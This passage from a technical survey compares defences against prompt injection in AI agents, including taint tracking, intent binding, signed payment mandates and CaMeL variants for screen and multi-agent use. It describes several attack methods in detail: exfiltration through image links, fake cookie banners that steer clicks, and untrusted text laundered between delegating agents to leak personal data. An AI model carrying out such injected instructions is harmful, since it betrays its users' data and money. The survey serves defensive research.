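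The gateway also allows more precise policies. In Microsoft's example for Teams, a message is sent automatically if the context is trusted. Otherwise, the policy looks up the channel's members and allows the message if all of them may already read its contents. If some may not, the user gets an approval request that names them, which is more useful than a general question about whether to send the message. Microsoft adds that a policy can treat a link to an unapproved website as a public channel. This rule would not have stopped EchoLeak, because the attack's image address pointed to an approved Microsoft domain.

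### When one untrusted item restricts the whole run

Because a context label can't become less restrictive, a single untrusted item limits everything the agent does afterwards, even steps unrelated to it. This is called over-tainting. In one AgentDojo task, the user named the Slack channel to use, but the planner requested a list of all channels. The list was untrusted, so FIDES blocked the rest of the task.

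*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* attributes many such failures to the planner's lack of information about the policies. Its agent, Prudentia, runs on top of FIDES and keeps the underlying checks unchanged, but gives the planner the current context label and each tool's policy. Before opening a variable, the planner has to state why it needs the contents and which calls it intends to make next.

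Prudentia also lets the user endorse a piece of data, which changes its label from untrusted to trusted. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items that each need a consequential action, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate calls. But if a stranger has hidden an eleventh item in the email, endorsement makes that item trusted too, and the user loses the chance to notice it when asked to approve its call. Endorsement is convenient for short texts that the user has read, but risky for long ones.

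The Prudentia paper argues that the usual tests are unfair to systems like FIDES because they count a blocked call as a failure and compare the result with an undefended agent that never needs permission. Real products often ask before every consequential action. The paper therefore measures how many AgentDojo tasks each agent can finish with no approvals at all. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that asks before every consequential action finished 24.3% of tasks, a basic planner with labels 35.5%, FIDES 50.1% and Prudentia 59.1%.

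With o4-mini and unlimited approvals, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES across completed tasks (19.2 against 36.8), but it completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). The runs included no attacks and assumed that the user approves every request, so the counts measure how often users are interrupted, not how well they judge the requests.

On WASP, a benchmark for agents that use simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit, Prudentia allowed no attacks and needed no approvals. The user's tasks are to post a comment or upvote a post, and neither requires the agent to read what strangers have written. Over-tainting is mainly a problem when the agent has to read such text.

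### Tracking influence more finely

A more ambitious remedy for over-tainting is to work out which untrusted text influenced an action and restrict only that action. In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) try to trace that influence after a run has finished. Their tool, NeuroTaint, searches the log for links between untrusted sources and sensitive tool calls. It looks for text copied or paraphrased into a call, and for content that the agent stored in memory and used in a later session.

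If none of the source's content appears in the call, NeuroTaint checks whether the source influenced the agent's decision. It replaces the source with a neutral placeholder and uses a language model to predict whether the agent would still have made the same call. If the prediction is no, NeuroTaint reports that the source influenced the call.

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios of their own, half of which involved real influence. It missed 13 of the 200 real cases and raised 16 false alarms. A version of FIDES that they used as a detector missed 92 and raised 106 false alarms. The F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 0.928 for NeuroTaint and 0.522 for the FIDES version.

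The comparison is less informative than it seems from those scores, because Cai and colleagues' version of FIDES probably doesn't behave like the original. FIDES is supposed to block actions that might be unsafe, so a high rate of false alarms is expected, but the misses are surprising. In four of the 20 agent frameworks, their version flagged nothing, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. It also missed cases in which an untrusted search result changed the agent's choice of tool, although the original design would have labelled the whole conversation untrusted once the planner had read that result.

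NeuroTaint gives a more specific but less certain explanation of what happened, because it depends on similarity thresholds and on a model's estimate of what another model would have done. Most of its misses involved content that the agent had paraphrased repeatedly or retrieved from memory. It also reports influence only after the agent has acted, so it can help with an investigation but can't prevent a payment.

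*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks each call before it runs. It records where each value in a run came from and compares every argument of a new call with those earlier values. It then looks for a recorded path from an untrusted or private source to an unsafe effect, and can block the call to cut that path. It separately checks whether the user's request authorised the call's effects. This lets an agent read a hostile page and still make a call, as long as no recorded path connects the two.

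PACE can lose track of untrusted text if the model rewrites it before using it, because the new text may match nothing in the record. Li and colleagues say their check for private data can miss data that has been paraphrased, translated or split into fragments. FIDES avoids this problem by assuming that everything in the conversation influenced the output. PACE's formal guarantees also apply to a stricter version than the one Li and colleagues tested. The tested version can restore a call that the path check has blocked if the user's request appears to authorise it.

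Across eight benchmarks and three models, PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in 14. It reduced utility by at most three points on the full benchmarks. Li and colleagues also report that FIDES did worse than no defence on WASP, with a 40.5% attack success rate against 19.0% for an undefended agent using the same Qwen model. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* describes FIDES's results on that benchmark as similar to Prudentia's, which allowed no attacks. The two papers used different models and probably different labels or policies, since hiding strangers' text from the planner seems unlikely to double the number of successful attacks.

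Li and colleagues also tested the parts of PACE separately, using the Qwen model on a smaller set of cases. On AgentDojo, the path check alone reduced attack success from 37.4% to zero, but it cut task completion from 76.8% to 13.6%. The check against the user's request also stopped every attack, and the agent still completed 64.6% of its tasks.

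## Tying each action to what the user authorised

PACE's path check depends on where data came from, while its other check depends on what the user asked for. In Invariant Labs' GitHub demonstration, the user's request did not require opening a private repository, so a system that compared each call with the request could have stopped the agent before it read anything secret.

This approach is sometimes called intent binding, but the term isn't settled. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) calls its version privilege control, and *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) uses the term fine-grained authorisation. *The Task Shield* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2024) calls its version task alignment, and *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) uses the same phrase for a check in Google's browser. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) includes "Verifiable Intent,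 Not Inferred Action" among its principles. CaMeL's fixed plan is also a record of intent, since the planner writes it from the user's request alone.

The main designs differ in who writes the record and what does the checking.

| Design | Record of the intent | Who writes it | What the system checks, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for one task, as in Progent | A list of permitted tool calls | A model, from the request, with updates during the task | Code compares each call with the list before running it |
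| A judging model, as in Task Shield and Chrome | The user's request | The user | A model judges each proposed action before it runs |
| User approval | The user's answer to a prompt | The user, during the task | Code looks for an unused approval that covers the call |
| Signed mandates, as in AP2 | A signed purchase, or signed limits on one | The shopping agent drafts it and the user approves it | Code at the merchant and payment companies checks it before the sale |

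### Rules for one task

A Progent policy is a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool when the arguments meet certain conditions. Ordinary code checks every call against the list and blocks any call that no rule allows. The agent receives an error message with the reason, so it can continue with the rest of the task.

A language model writes the first list from the user's request and the tool descriptions, before the agent has read any outside text. It can then propose changes as the agent learns more. In Shi and colleagues' example, the user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list in a certain email:

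1. The first list of rules allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes new rules for reading mail, looking up the user's Slack details and sending Slack messages.
3. The lookup returns the user's Slack name, and the model limits Slack messages to that name.
4. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If this fools the model, it proposes a rule that allows outgoing email.

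The limit on Slack recipients only removes permissions, so Progent applies it automatically. The new tools for the to-do list and the rule for outgoing email both add permissions, so they need approval. To tell the difference, Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

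A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can therefore shrink but never grow. Shi and colleagues call this monotonic confinement.

The solver can detect a request for more permission but can't determine whether the request is justified. The to-do list and the stranger's instruction both arrive by email, and both require a tool the agent didn't have. Whoever approves the changes has to tell them apart. A developer can have Progent refuse all such changes, but then the agent in the example can't finish its task.

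Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% of the time with it. On a second benchmark, ASB, the two rates were 70.3% and 3.9%. In these runs, the system approved every request for more permission, to simulate a careless user, so the solver's guarantee prevented nothing and the 1.0% depended on which rules the model chose.

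Most of the protection came from the first list. When Shi and colleagues turned off all later changes, attack success was still only 2.5%. As with CaMeL's fixed plan, the first list probably protects well because many of AgentDojo's attacks need calls outside the user's task. Shi and colleagues left out two attacks in the Travel suite that only steer the agent towards a different hotel. In an independent test with a much smaller model, Narisetty and colleagues also found a large reduction in attack success.

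### A model that judges each action

Task Shield treats the user's request as the record of what they authorised. A language model extracts the instructions in each message, including tool results and the agent's own plans, and scores each instruction from 0 to 1 on how much it contributes to each thing the user asked for. If an instruction's scores add up to zero, Task Shield treats it as misaligned. It then blocks the tool call, or adds a warning to the tool result and reminds the agent of the user's goals.

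Checking each action against what the user authorised can catch instructions that look harmless. Jia and colleagues describe a user who wants the preparation steps for spaghetti carbonara from a menu. The menu's footer contains an instruction to give preparation steps and costs for every dish. A detector for malicious text might not flag this instruction, but following it wouldn't serve the user's request.

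On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Task Shield reduced attack success from 47.69% to 2.07%. The agent completed 69.79% of user tasks under attack, up from 50.08%. These figures don't support a ranking of Task Shield against Progent, because the undefended GPT-4o agents in the two papers differed by almost eight points.

Task Shield's judge reads the attacker's text, so the text might fool it too. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks could exploit this and that a weaker model might judge badly. The threshold is also lenient, since an instruction passes if the judge finds it contributes even slightly to the task.

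Google's design for Chrome's agent, published in December 2025, uses a separate model to approve actions, so that the approving model does not read an attacker's text. The agent's main model reads web pages and proposes actions. The second model, the User Alignment Critic, receives only metadata about each proposed action and approves or vetoes it. After a veto, the main model must revise its plan, and after repeated failures it can return control to the user. Parker credits the Dual LLM pattern and CaMeL as partial inspirations.

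The critic has less information than Task Shield's judge. It could block a bank transfer during a search for recipes. But if the user wants to pay a bill shown on a page, a critic that can't read the page probably can't tell whether the agent has the right account number.

Chrome therefore has other layers. For each task, a gating function that doesn't see untrusted web content determines which websites the agent may read and which it may also click or type on. The first version tracked only the sites where the agent may do both. Ordinary code blocks any web address the model writes unless it is a known public address, because a made-up address could carry private data out, as in EchoLeak. Parker gives no attack success rates for these layers, so it's hard to tell how much each one helps.

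### Approving "send" and approving the message

Chrome's agent also asks the user to confirm before it visits banking or medical sites or signs in with a saved password. Before making a purchase or sending a message, it tries to get permission or has the user complete the last step. How much these confirmations protect the user depends on exactly what they cover.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) compares two kinds of approval. In both examples, an agent reads an email, a user named Alice approves a reply, and the agent sends it. The agent's memory also contains private data that its plan never sends. The incoming email contains an instruction to send that data to the attacker.

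In the first example, Alice's approval covers the next use of the "send" tool, whatever the message contains. Suppose Alice approves her reply, but the model follows the injected instruction before the agent sends that reply. The system finds an unused approval for "send" and allows the private data to be sent. That uses up the approval, so the system blocks Alice's own reply. Her approval works like the compiler's license at Tymshare, which applied to any file in SYSX, except that the approval is good for only one use.

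In the second example, Alice approves the exact message, so the attacker can no longer substitute another. The system blocks the injected call because its text is different, and her approval can still be used for the reply.

Exact approval still leaks a little information through timing. If the private data happens to be identical to Alice's reply, the injected call matches her approval, so the system allows it. The system then blocks the planned reply because the approval has already been used.

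| | Private data differs from the reply | Private data is the same as the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Injected call | Blocked | Allowed |
| Planned reply | Allowed | Blocked |
| What the attacker receives | Alice's reply, at the planned step | Alice's reply, one step early |

The attacker receives the same single message in both cases, but one who can tell that it came one step early learns that the private data matches it. Dongol has proved that the agent is secure against an attacker who sees only the contents and order of messages, but not against one who also sees their timing.

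How much this leak matters depends on the secret. A long private document will almost never match a reply, and learning that it doesn't match reveals next to nothing. But if the secret is a yes or a no and Alice's reply is "yes", the timing reveals the secret completely.

### Signed mandates for purchases

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* applies exact approval to purchases that involve several companies, using two signed records. The Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy these particular items, and the Payment Mandate shows the payment companies that the agent may pay for them.

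If the user is present, the merchant first signs the final contents of the basket. The shopping agent then drafts the two mandates and passes them to a "trusted surface", a screen that must run without a language model. The screen shows the user the purchase, gets their consent and signs the mandates. Both mandates contain a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint) of the merchant's signed basket, so the agent can't reuse them for a different basket.

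If the user will be absent when the agent buys something, they have to authorise the purchase before its details are known. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example "buy these shoes for me when the price drops below $100". The agent first has to repeat back what it thinks it should buy. The user then approves an "open" mandate, which can limit the merchants, products, price and total budget. Later the agent fills in a "closed" mandate for a specific basket and signs it with its own key. The merchant and the payment companies check that the purchase is within the limits. For example, if the open mandate allows one pair of shoes, red or blue, and one pair of socks, the merchant has to refuse a basket with both pairs of shoes.

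These checks take place outside the agent. If an injection takes over a shopping agent completely, the agent still can't produce the user's signature, and AP2 explicitly treats such an agent as a potential attacker. Progent and Task Shield depend on software that runs alongside the agent for their protection.

AP2 also requires evidence of who the user is, such as a fingerprint or face scan. This matters in cases like Meta's support assistant, where the request itself came from the stranger. Progent treats the user's request as benign, and Task Shield checks everything else against that request, so neither would have detected that the stranger was an impostor. But AP2 also lets a trusted agent provider sign in place of the user, and the evidence is then only as reliable as the provider's own checks.

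AP2 is still changing. It originally had an Intent Mandate and a Cart Mandate, which version 0.2 replaced with the open and closed forms. In April 2026, Google donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. According to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*, a working group there will draw on AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent framework.

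### Requests that leave the action open

It's easy to check an action against "email Alice an update", which names the tool and the recipient, but harder to check one against "complete my to-do list tasks", which names neither. Jia and colleagues treat the items on such a list as legitimate parts of the user's request, even though they come from a tool. This lets their agent complete a kind of task that CaMeL and FIDES handle badly. But if other people can add items to the list, a payment added by a stranger fits the wording of the request as well as an electricity bill the user added.

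Shi and colleagues acknowledge that an ambiguous request can lead to rules that are too broad. They therefore narrow the rules as information arrives and require approval for anything wider, which they say reduces the risk but can't eliminate it.

In AP2's second example, the user wants two concert tickets near the main stage for no more than $1,000. A merchant's code can easily check the price, but "near" has to become something definite, such as a list of acceptable tickets. AP2 has the user approve the agent's interpretation, and a merchant who is unsure can require the user to come back and confirm. However, the specification doesn't cover how the agent works out what the user wants. If a hostile web page has misled the agent before the user gives approval, the draft mandate may contain the wrong item, and the user has to notice.

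Some requests can't succeed unless the agent follows outside instructions. Li, Cao and Xiao describe a user who asks an agent to log in to a website. The site emails a one-time code and tells the agent to enter it on a confirmation page. Their system, ToolFence, lets outside text suggest such a step but checks it against permissions derived from the user's request. If the initial permissions omit a legitimate step, a separate model decides whether to add it.

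### The right action with a wrong value

An attacker may only need to change a detail of an action the user authorised. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a bill, but a message from another source supplies a different account number. The tool and the amount still match what the user authorised, so a rule that allows the payment tool would let the payment through. A judge that checks only whether paying serves the task might also allow it.

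ToolFence records where each important argument must come from. In this case the recipient must come from the bill, so ordinary code rejects an account number from any other source. It also rejects a duplicate payment. Li, Cao and Xiao report that, with the model Qwen3-max, ToolFence reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 21.2% to zero and lowered the task completion rate without attacks by 2 percentage points. In a subset of runs that they timed, ToolFence took 1.63 times as long as an undefended agent, while CaMeL took 12.95 times as long.

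This combines intent binding with taint tracking, because the request determines which source is acceptable and the system must track where the value came from. It doesn't help if the attacker has changed the bill itself.

Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions the task needs. They argue that an attacker who controls an information source can falsify the information, and that even a person couldn't detect this. That argument is reasonable for hotel reviews but less convincing for payments, because a company can compare the account number on a bill with the one it has used before. A Progent rule could require such a match if somebody supplied the list of known accounts.

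### When the model writes the wrong rules

Progent's code enforces its rules reliably, but a model writes most of those rules. Narisetty and colleagues note that this makes the whole system harder to verify, since a security check should be small enough for people to examine. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that hostile text in a tool result may lead to an update that loosens the rules.

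Shi and colleagues answer that the solver catches every loosening, so a manipulated model can't add permissions unnoticed. The model also decides whether to consider an update before it sees the tool result, although it does see the result when it writes the new rules. An organisation can add fixed rules, and the model can't permit a call that these forbid. In their tests, attacks aimed at the update process raised the attack success rate only slightly, even with automatic approval. The rate also stayed below 5% with each model they tested for writing the rules.

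None of this corrects a first list that was too broad. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools that seemed relevant to the task and had names and descriptions much like those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have identified these without knowing in advance which tools to trust. When they used such knowledge to write rules by hand, the attack success rate fell to zero.

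Rules for tool calls also don't cover what the agent writes to its user, so Progent would not have stopped EchoLeak.

### Approval by habit

Each of these designs leaves some difficult decisions to a person, so each is vulnerable to approval fatigue, the habit of approving requests without reading them. Li, Cao and Xiao, citing earlier work, write that users accept the vast majority of permission prompts. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness. But a user who has approved fifty harmless requests in a row is badly prepared to notice a harmful one.

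Exact approval is safer, but it requires more attention, which users run out of. To benefit from the protection in Dongol's second example, Alice has to read the whole message each time, whereas she could answer "allow the agent to send?" in a second.

Most designers respond by asking for approval less often. In Progent's AgentDojo runs, only 6% of rule updates needed approval, but a long task can involve many updates, so the figure doesn't show how often a user would face a prompt. Shi and colleagues also report no successful attacks when a person reviewed every rule and every request for more permission. However, they assumed a security-conscious reviewer who would never allow unrestricted payments and would reject a malicious address. The 0% attack success rate is therefore what Progent could achieve with an ideal user. With automatic approval, which is equivalent to a user who approves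 every request without reading it, the rate was 1.0%. The gap is small on AgentDojo because the model rarely proposes a dangerous rule.

ToolFence has an isolated model, instead of a person, review new permissions. This saves the user's attention but brings back the risk that a model will misjudge. AP2 has the user decide at the start of the task. A user who has just asked for a pair of shoes signs one set of limits, and is likely to read them because they restate the request. But the user authorises the purchase without seeing it, so if they set a careless limit, such as a $1,000 budget for $100 shoes, a misled agent could spend the full amount.

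## CaMeL for agents that operate a computer screen

A computer-use agent works through the same screen as a person, normally by taking a screenshot, choosing a click or some keystrokes, and repeating. This lets it use almost any application without a special connection, but it makes CaMeL's fixed plan much harder to write. A planner can write a program around a tool such as `send_email` without seeing the mailbox. But a plan made of clicks and keystrokes depends on whether a browser is open, which page is showing and where the search box is. Giving the planner a screenshot would supply this information but also expose it to attack, because the image mixes the application's own buttons with advertisements, reviews and messages that an attacker may have written.

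The actions are also less informative than a call to `send_email`, which specifies its effect and recipient. A call to `click(x, y)` could log in, delete a file or open a malicious website, depending on what is at those coordinates.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, January 2026) presents CaMeL-NOVA ("Navigating via Observation, Verification, and Action"), a version of CaMeL for agents that operate a computer screen. The researchers argue that although screens vary endlessly, the situations an agent is likely to meet at any one step are predictable enough to plan for. Three of the nine researchers, including Ilia Shumailov, who also worked on the original CaMeL, list AI Sequrity Company as their affiliation, so they may have a commercial interest in the approach. However, the team also demonstrates attacks on its own design.

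### A cookie banner that may not be there

CaMeL-NOVA's planner writes one branching program before anything runs. At each stage, the program either has a quarantined vision model describe the screen or reads the text and buttons from the page's underlying structure. A quarantined language model then compares this observation with a statement the planner wrote in advance. Ordinary code uses the answer to select a branch before the program clicks or types.

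Many websites open with a cookie banner that covers part of the page. Much simplified, a plan deals with that possibility like this:

```
page = get_page_elements()
banner = verify_hypothesis(page, "A cookie popup with an accept button is visible")
if banner == "OK":
    button = find("a button to accept all cookies")
    if button is not None:
        click(button)
```

If the check finds a banner, the vision model returns the coordinates of the button and the program clicks there. Otherwise the program continues with the user's task. Real plans try several descriptions of the button and two ways of finding it, and check whether the screen changed after the click.

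The planner can predict from its training that cookie banners are common and that the button probably reads "Accept all" or "I agree". It never receives information about whether this page has a banner or where the button is, because the interpreter passes the coordinates straight to the click. If the page shows a kind of popup that the planner didn't predict, the program can't adapt to it.

Almost every browsing task needs a routine like this, so Foerster and colleagues put it in the planner's standing instructions. Navigating a particular website is harder to prepare for. One test task, "Browse the natural products database", starts on drugs.com, where the right link is on a page of drug categories. Without strong prompting to stay on the site, planners tended to search the web for other natural-products databases they had learned about in training. The planner has to guess the route, whereas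 a person would click around until they found the right page.

### Forty branches

Foerster and colleagues compared these plans with the ones CaMeL writes for AgentDojo, and with plans for screen tasks written without the observe-verify-act instructions:

| Average per plan | AgentDojo | Screen tasks, basic instructions | Screen tasks, CaMeL-NOVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
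| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 71.6 | 213.3 |
| Branches that depend only on values inside the plan | 79.4% | 7.0% | 9.4% |

About half of the steps in a CaMeL-NOVA plan are fallbacks that don't run, but they are still worth including. On 60 tasks with the same small vision model, the agent solved 35 within three attempts using CaMeL-NOVA's plans and 11 using the basic plans.

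The last row of the table matters for security because it shows what the branches in a plan depend on. Most branches in an AgentDojo plan depend on things like loop counters, which an outsider can't change. In a CaMeL-NOVA plan, nine out of ten branches depend on what a model observed on the screen or on whether an earlier action worked.

The choice of planner affected results more than the choice of vision model did. Three quite different vision models each solved between 65% and 68% of the 60 tasks within five attempts. When Foerster and colleagues tried nine planners on 17 tasks, the number solved ranged from 4 to 12. GPT-5 solved the most, but only 3 of the 17 on its first attempt.

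### Five attempts against one

In the paper's main results, CaMeL-NOVA retains up to 57% of frontier models' performance on OSWorld and improves smaller open models by up to 19%. OSWorld is a benchmark of 369 tasks in real desktop applications such as Chrome and LibreOffice, with scripts that check the outcome.

Both results use a measure called pass@k, the share of tasks for which at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, then for that task

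pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A task with a one-in-four chance of success therefore has a 76% chance of being solved at least once in five attempts. This is an upper bound on the success rate a user would get, because it assumes someone can always identify the successful attempt. The benchmark uses a script to do this, and its failed attempts harm nobody. On a real computer, a failed attempt may already have deleted a file or sent a message. Foerster and colleagues suggest that developers could build a selector to choose among plans. The planner can write the candidate plans in parallel, since none depends on how an earlier one failed.

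The 57% is a share of the 109 tasks that an undefended agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved in one attempt. With CaMeL-NOVA, the same model solved 62 of them at least once in five attempts, and 31 (28%) on the first attempt. The comparison is somewhat unfair to CaMeL-NOVA, because the undefended agent would probably fail some of the 109 on a second run.

The 19% appears to be a relative gain, from 24.4% to 29.0%, for a small open model called UI-TARS. The defended agent had three attempts at each task, while the undefended agent had one. Both percentages also include 30 tasks that the benchmark can't check and counts as successes. Without those, the undefended agent solved 60 of 339 tasks, while CaMeL-NOVA solved 51 on the first attempt and 77 within three. With one attempt each, the defence lowered the score slightly, even though a frontier model wrote the defended agent's plans.

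Other researchers measured much larger losses. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) tested the design on 36 OSWorld tasks with two newer planners. It completed 8.3% of them with either planner, compared with 58.3% for undefended agents. *Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) used 400 tasks on simulated websites and measured 13.2% completion, compared with 55.1% undefended. These are averages over single attempts, so the comparable CaMeL-NOVA figure is the 15% it scored on its first attempt at the full OSWorld set, not the 57%.

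Undefended agents have also improved a lot. The Claude agent in Foerster and colleagues' baseline scored 37.7% with a limit of 15 steps per task. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* for August 2026 lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0%, with up to 100 steps, and the best agent at 90.2%. Nobody has yet shown how much of that performance an agent would keep if its planner couldn't see the screen.

### Branch steering

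In branch steering, an attacker causes the vision model to report something false, which sends the program down a branch already in the plan. The plan keeps its control-flow integrity because no step has been added. In Foerster and colleagues' main example, an advertisement looks like a cookie banner, so the program takes its cookie branch and clicks to accept, which opens the attacker's website. The attack is similar to Bob's false address in the original CaMeL example, but there the false data supplied a value, while here it can also select which steps run.

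The plan limits what the attacker can gain. One false answer may be enough to redirect the agent or make its task fail. But to steal money, the attacker needs a plan that already includes a payment and an agent logged in to the right account. They also have to falsify at least two answers consistently, such as the locations of the recipient field and the confirmation button.

However, a fixed list of clicks guarantees less than a fixed list of named tool calls. Choudhary and colleagues demonstrated this with an agent whose task was to upvote a particular post. In four of five runs, misleading content on the page caused it to downvote a different post. The program took the right branch and clicked when the plan called for it, but in the wrong place. Choudhary and colleagues treat this as separate from branch steering because the attacker didn't change the branch.

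### Why a rule about clicks is hard to write

The original CaMeL handles false data with policies, such as a rule that an email's recipient must come from a trusted source. A click has only two coordinates to check. They come from a model that has processed the whole screen, so CaMeL would tag them as untrusted whether they point to a real button or a fake one. A policy based on those tags would either block nearly every click or offer no protection. A useful policy would need to depend on what the click does, such as submitting a payment, and the coordinates don't show that.

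Foerster and colleagues therefore left policies out of their tests and tried two cross-checks. In the first, a second model compares the vision model's answer with the page's underlying structure. The stricter version adds another independent model that examines the screenshot.

The structure check flagged 6 of 10 attacks with a fake cookie banner, and the stricter version flagged 5 of 10 against a more advanced form of the attack. The checking models missed the rest despite instructions to look for fake banners in advertisements. The first version also raised false alarms on 4 of 17 harmless tasks and the stricter one on 3, almost always because the models mistook a real cookie banner for a fake one. A different attack, aimed at the vision model itself, got past both versions. Ten runs are too few to show which version is better, but neither was reliable. Going from no check to the stricter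 version raised CaMeL-NOVA's token use from 1.88 to 6.57 times that of an undefended agent.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) describes a better place to enforce the rules, which is on the agent's outgoing web requests and tool calls. A click that submits a payment on a website also makes the browser send a web request, which usually names the operation and includes its details. The paper's system, COBRA, keeps the fixed plan, and the planner sets limits for each branch in advance, such as which sites the agent may contact and which values it may send. Ordinary code then checks each web request or tool call against the current branch's limits.

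They tested COBRA on their own branch-steering benchmark. In the 74 attack cases that all the agents could run, the attack succeeded 67 times against an undefended agent and 65 times against CaMeL-NOVA, so the fixed plan alone made almost no difference. COBRA stopped every attack in the benchmark. This is a strong result, but the same team designed both the attacks and the defence, and several of its members also worked on CaMeL-NOVA.

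COBRA's precision depends on an approved description of each website's operations, which few sites publish. Without one, it can only restrict which sites the agent contacts. In a test on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, all 14 attacks that misused an allowed site succeeded without descriptions, and none succeeded with them. COBRA also can't check a price that appears on the screen but not in the web request, or an action in a desktop program that sends no web request.

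COBRA's planner is still blind, and the tests of COBRA give a fairer estimate of how much that reduces task completion. When Claude Sonnet 5 filled every role and each agent had five attempts, COBRA completed 38.8% of 361 desktop tasks and an undefended agent completed 51.0%. Zingrillo and colleagues also report that COBRA solved 36 of 86 tasks on which CaMeL-NOVA solved 22. But COBRA had five attempts, while CaMeL-NOVA's total matches its published results after three, and COBRA could use some applications' tools directly.

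### Showing the planner part of the screen

Another option is to hide only the untrusted parts of the screen. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) replaces reviews, comments and advertisements on a web page with labelled blanks. The agent can then look at the rest of the page before each step. If it needs something from a blank, a quarantined model returns a typed answer, much as in Jacob and colleagues' agents.

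Choudhary and colleagues' Secure-CUA combines masking with CaMeL's programs. At each step, the planner receives the masked page and writes a short program for the next action only. The program fixes in advance which queries it will make about the hidden text and how it may use the answers. A separate model then locates the button on the masked page, so a misleading advertisement can't influence where the click lands. Secure-CUA completed 53.6% of tasks, close to the undefended agent's 55.1% and about four times CaMeL-NOVA's 13.2%. This suggests that CaMeL-NOVA's loss comes much more from planning without any view of the screen than from keeping untrusted text away from the planner.

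These designs are only as secure as the labels that determine what to hide. Choudhary and colleagues wrote the labels by hand for four websites. Nikolić and colleagues mostly rely on honest site owners to supply them, and otherwise have a language model infer them from the page's structure. When Seip and colleagues tested that automatic method, it left 37% to 44% of the untrusted free text visible. Their own system hides everything except what its rules identify as trusted. It left no untrusted free text visible, but it also hid 62% to 77% of the trusted elements. It completed 31% to 39% of 36 OSWorld tasks, compared with 8.3% for CaMeL-NOVA on the same tasks.

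## CaMeL when agents delegate to other agents

CaMeL-NOVA, COBRA and Secure-CUA each protect a single agent, but many companies divide work among several. Often, an orchestrator agent passes parts of the user's request to specialised agents, such as one that searches a database and one that sends messages. The orchestrator calls each one like a tool, and each treats the orchestrator's message as its user's request.

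Delegation is a problem for CaMeL because a CaMeL agent trusts its user's request and plans from it. In October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues, again including Ilia Shumailov, showed that an injection can take over a system of agents even when every agent in it runs CaMeL.

### From the database to the outbox

The example has an orchestrator, a database agent that can run queries, and a notification agent that can send emails and Slack messages. All three run CaMeL, with GPT-5.2 as both planner and quarantined model. The user asks the orchestrator to send Julie a Slack message summarizing all job applicants' details. The database contains a planted instruction to email the details to an outside address.

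1. The orchestrator's planner writes a program that gets the data from the database agent, has the quarantined model summarise it, and asks the notification agent to send Julie the summary.
2. The database agent's planner writes a program with a single query. The result returns to the orchestrator with the planted text in it, and neither planner reads it.
3. The quarantined model writes the summary, and the planted instruction survives in it.
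4. The orchestrator's program puts the summary into a sentence asking for it to go to Julie, and passes the whole sentence to the notification agent.
5. The notification agent's planner reads the sentence as its user's request. It writes a program that messages Julie and also emails the summary to the outside address.

The orchestrator and the database agent follow the same plans they would without an attack. The notification agent also follows CaMeL's rules, since its plan comes entirely from a request it received as trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it crosses from one agent to the next.

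The agents in this test had no policies, but a policy on the notification agent might not have helped. A rule that an email's recipient must come from a trusted source would let the outside address through, because the address arrived in the request. The check has to happen earlier, when the orchestrator calls the notification agent and the summary still has its tags.

The compiler at Tymshare had a similar problem, although Hardy didn't describe it as one of requests changing hands. Once the compiler had put the user's file name into its own request, the operating system had no record of who had chosen the name. CaMeL keeps such a record inside each agent, but loses it when the orchestrator turns a tagged value into an ordinary sentence. The security company Trail of Bits had already described agents as "confused deputies laundering malicious data from other agents" in *Hijacking multi-agent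 systems in your PajaMAS* (2025).

### Attacks that protection on each agent does stop

Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026), in *OMNI-LEAK*, attacked a similar trio of agents without CaMeL. Their database has a public table and a private one with employees' Social Security numbers, and the database agent can open the private table only for authorised users. The attacker isn't authorised, so they plant text in the public table. When a privileged user later asks something harmless, such as which department Mark works in, the database agent reads the planted text and fetches the Social Security numbers too. Its answer then leads the orchestrator to have the notification agent email the numbers to the attacker. At least one version of the attack worked on four of the five models tested, all now old.

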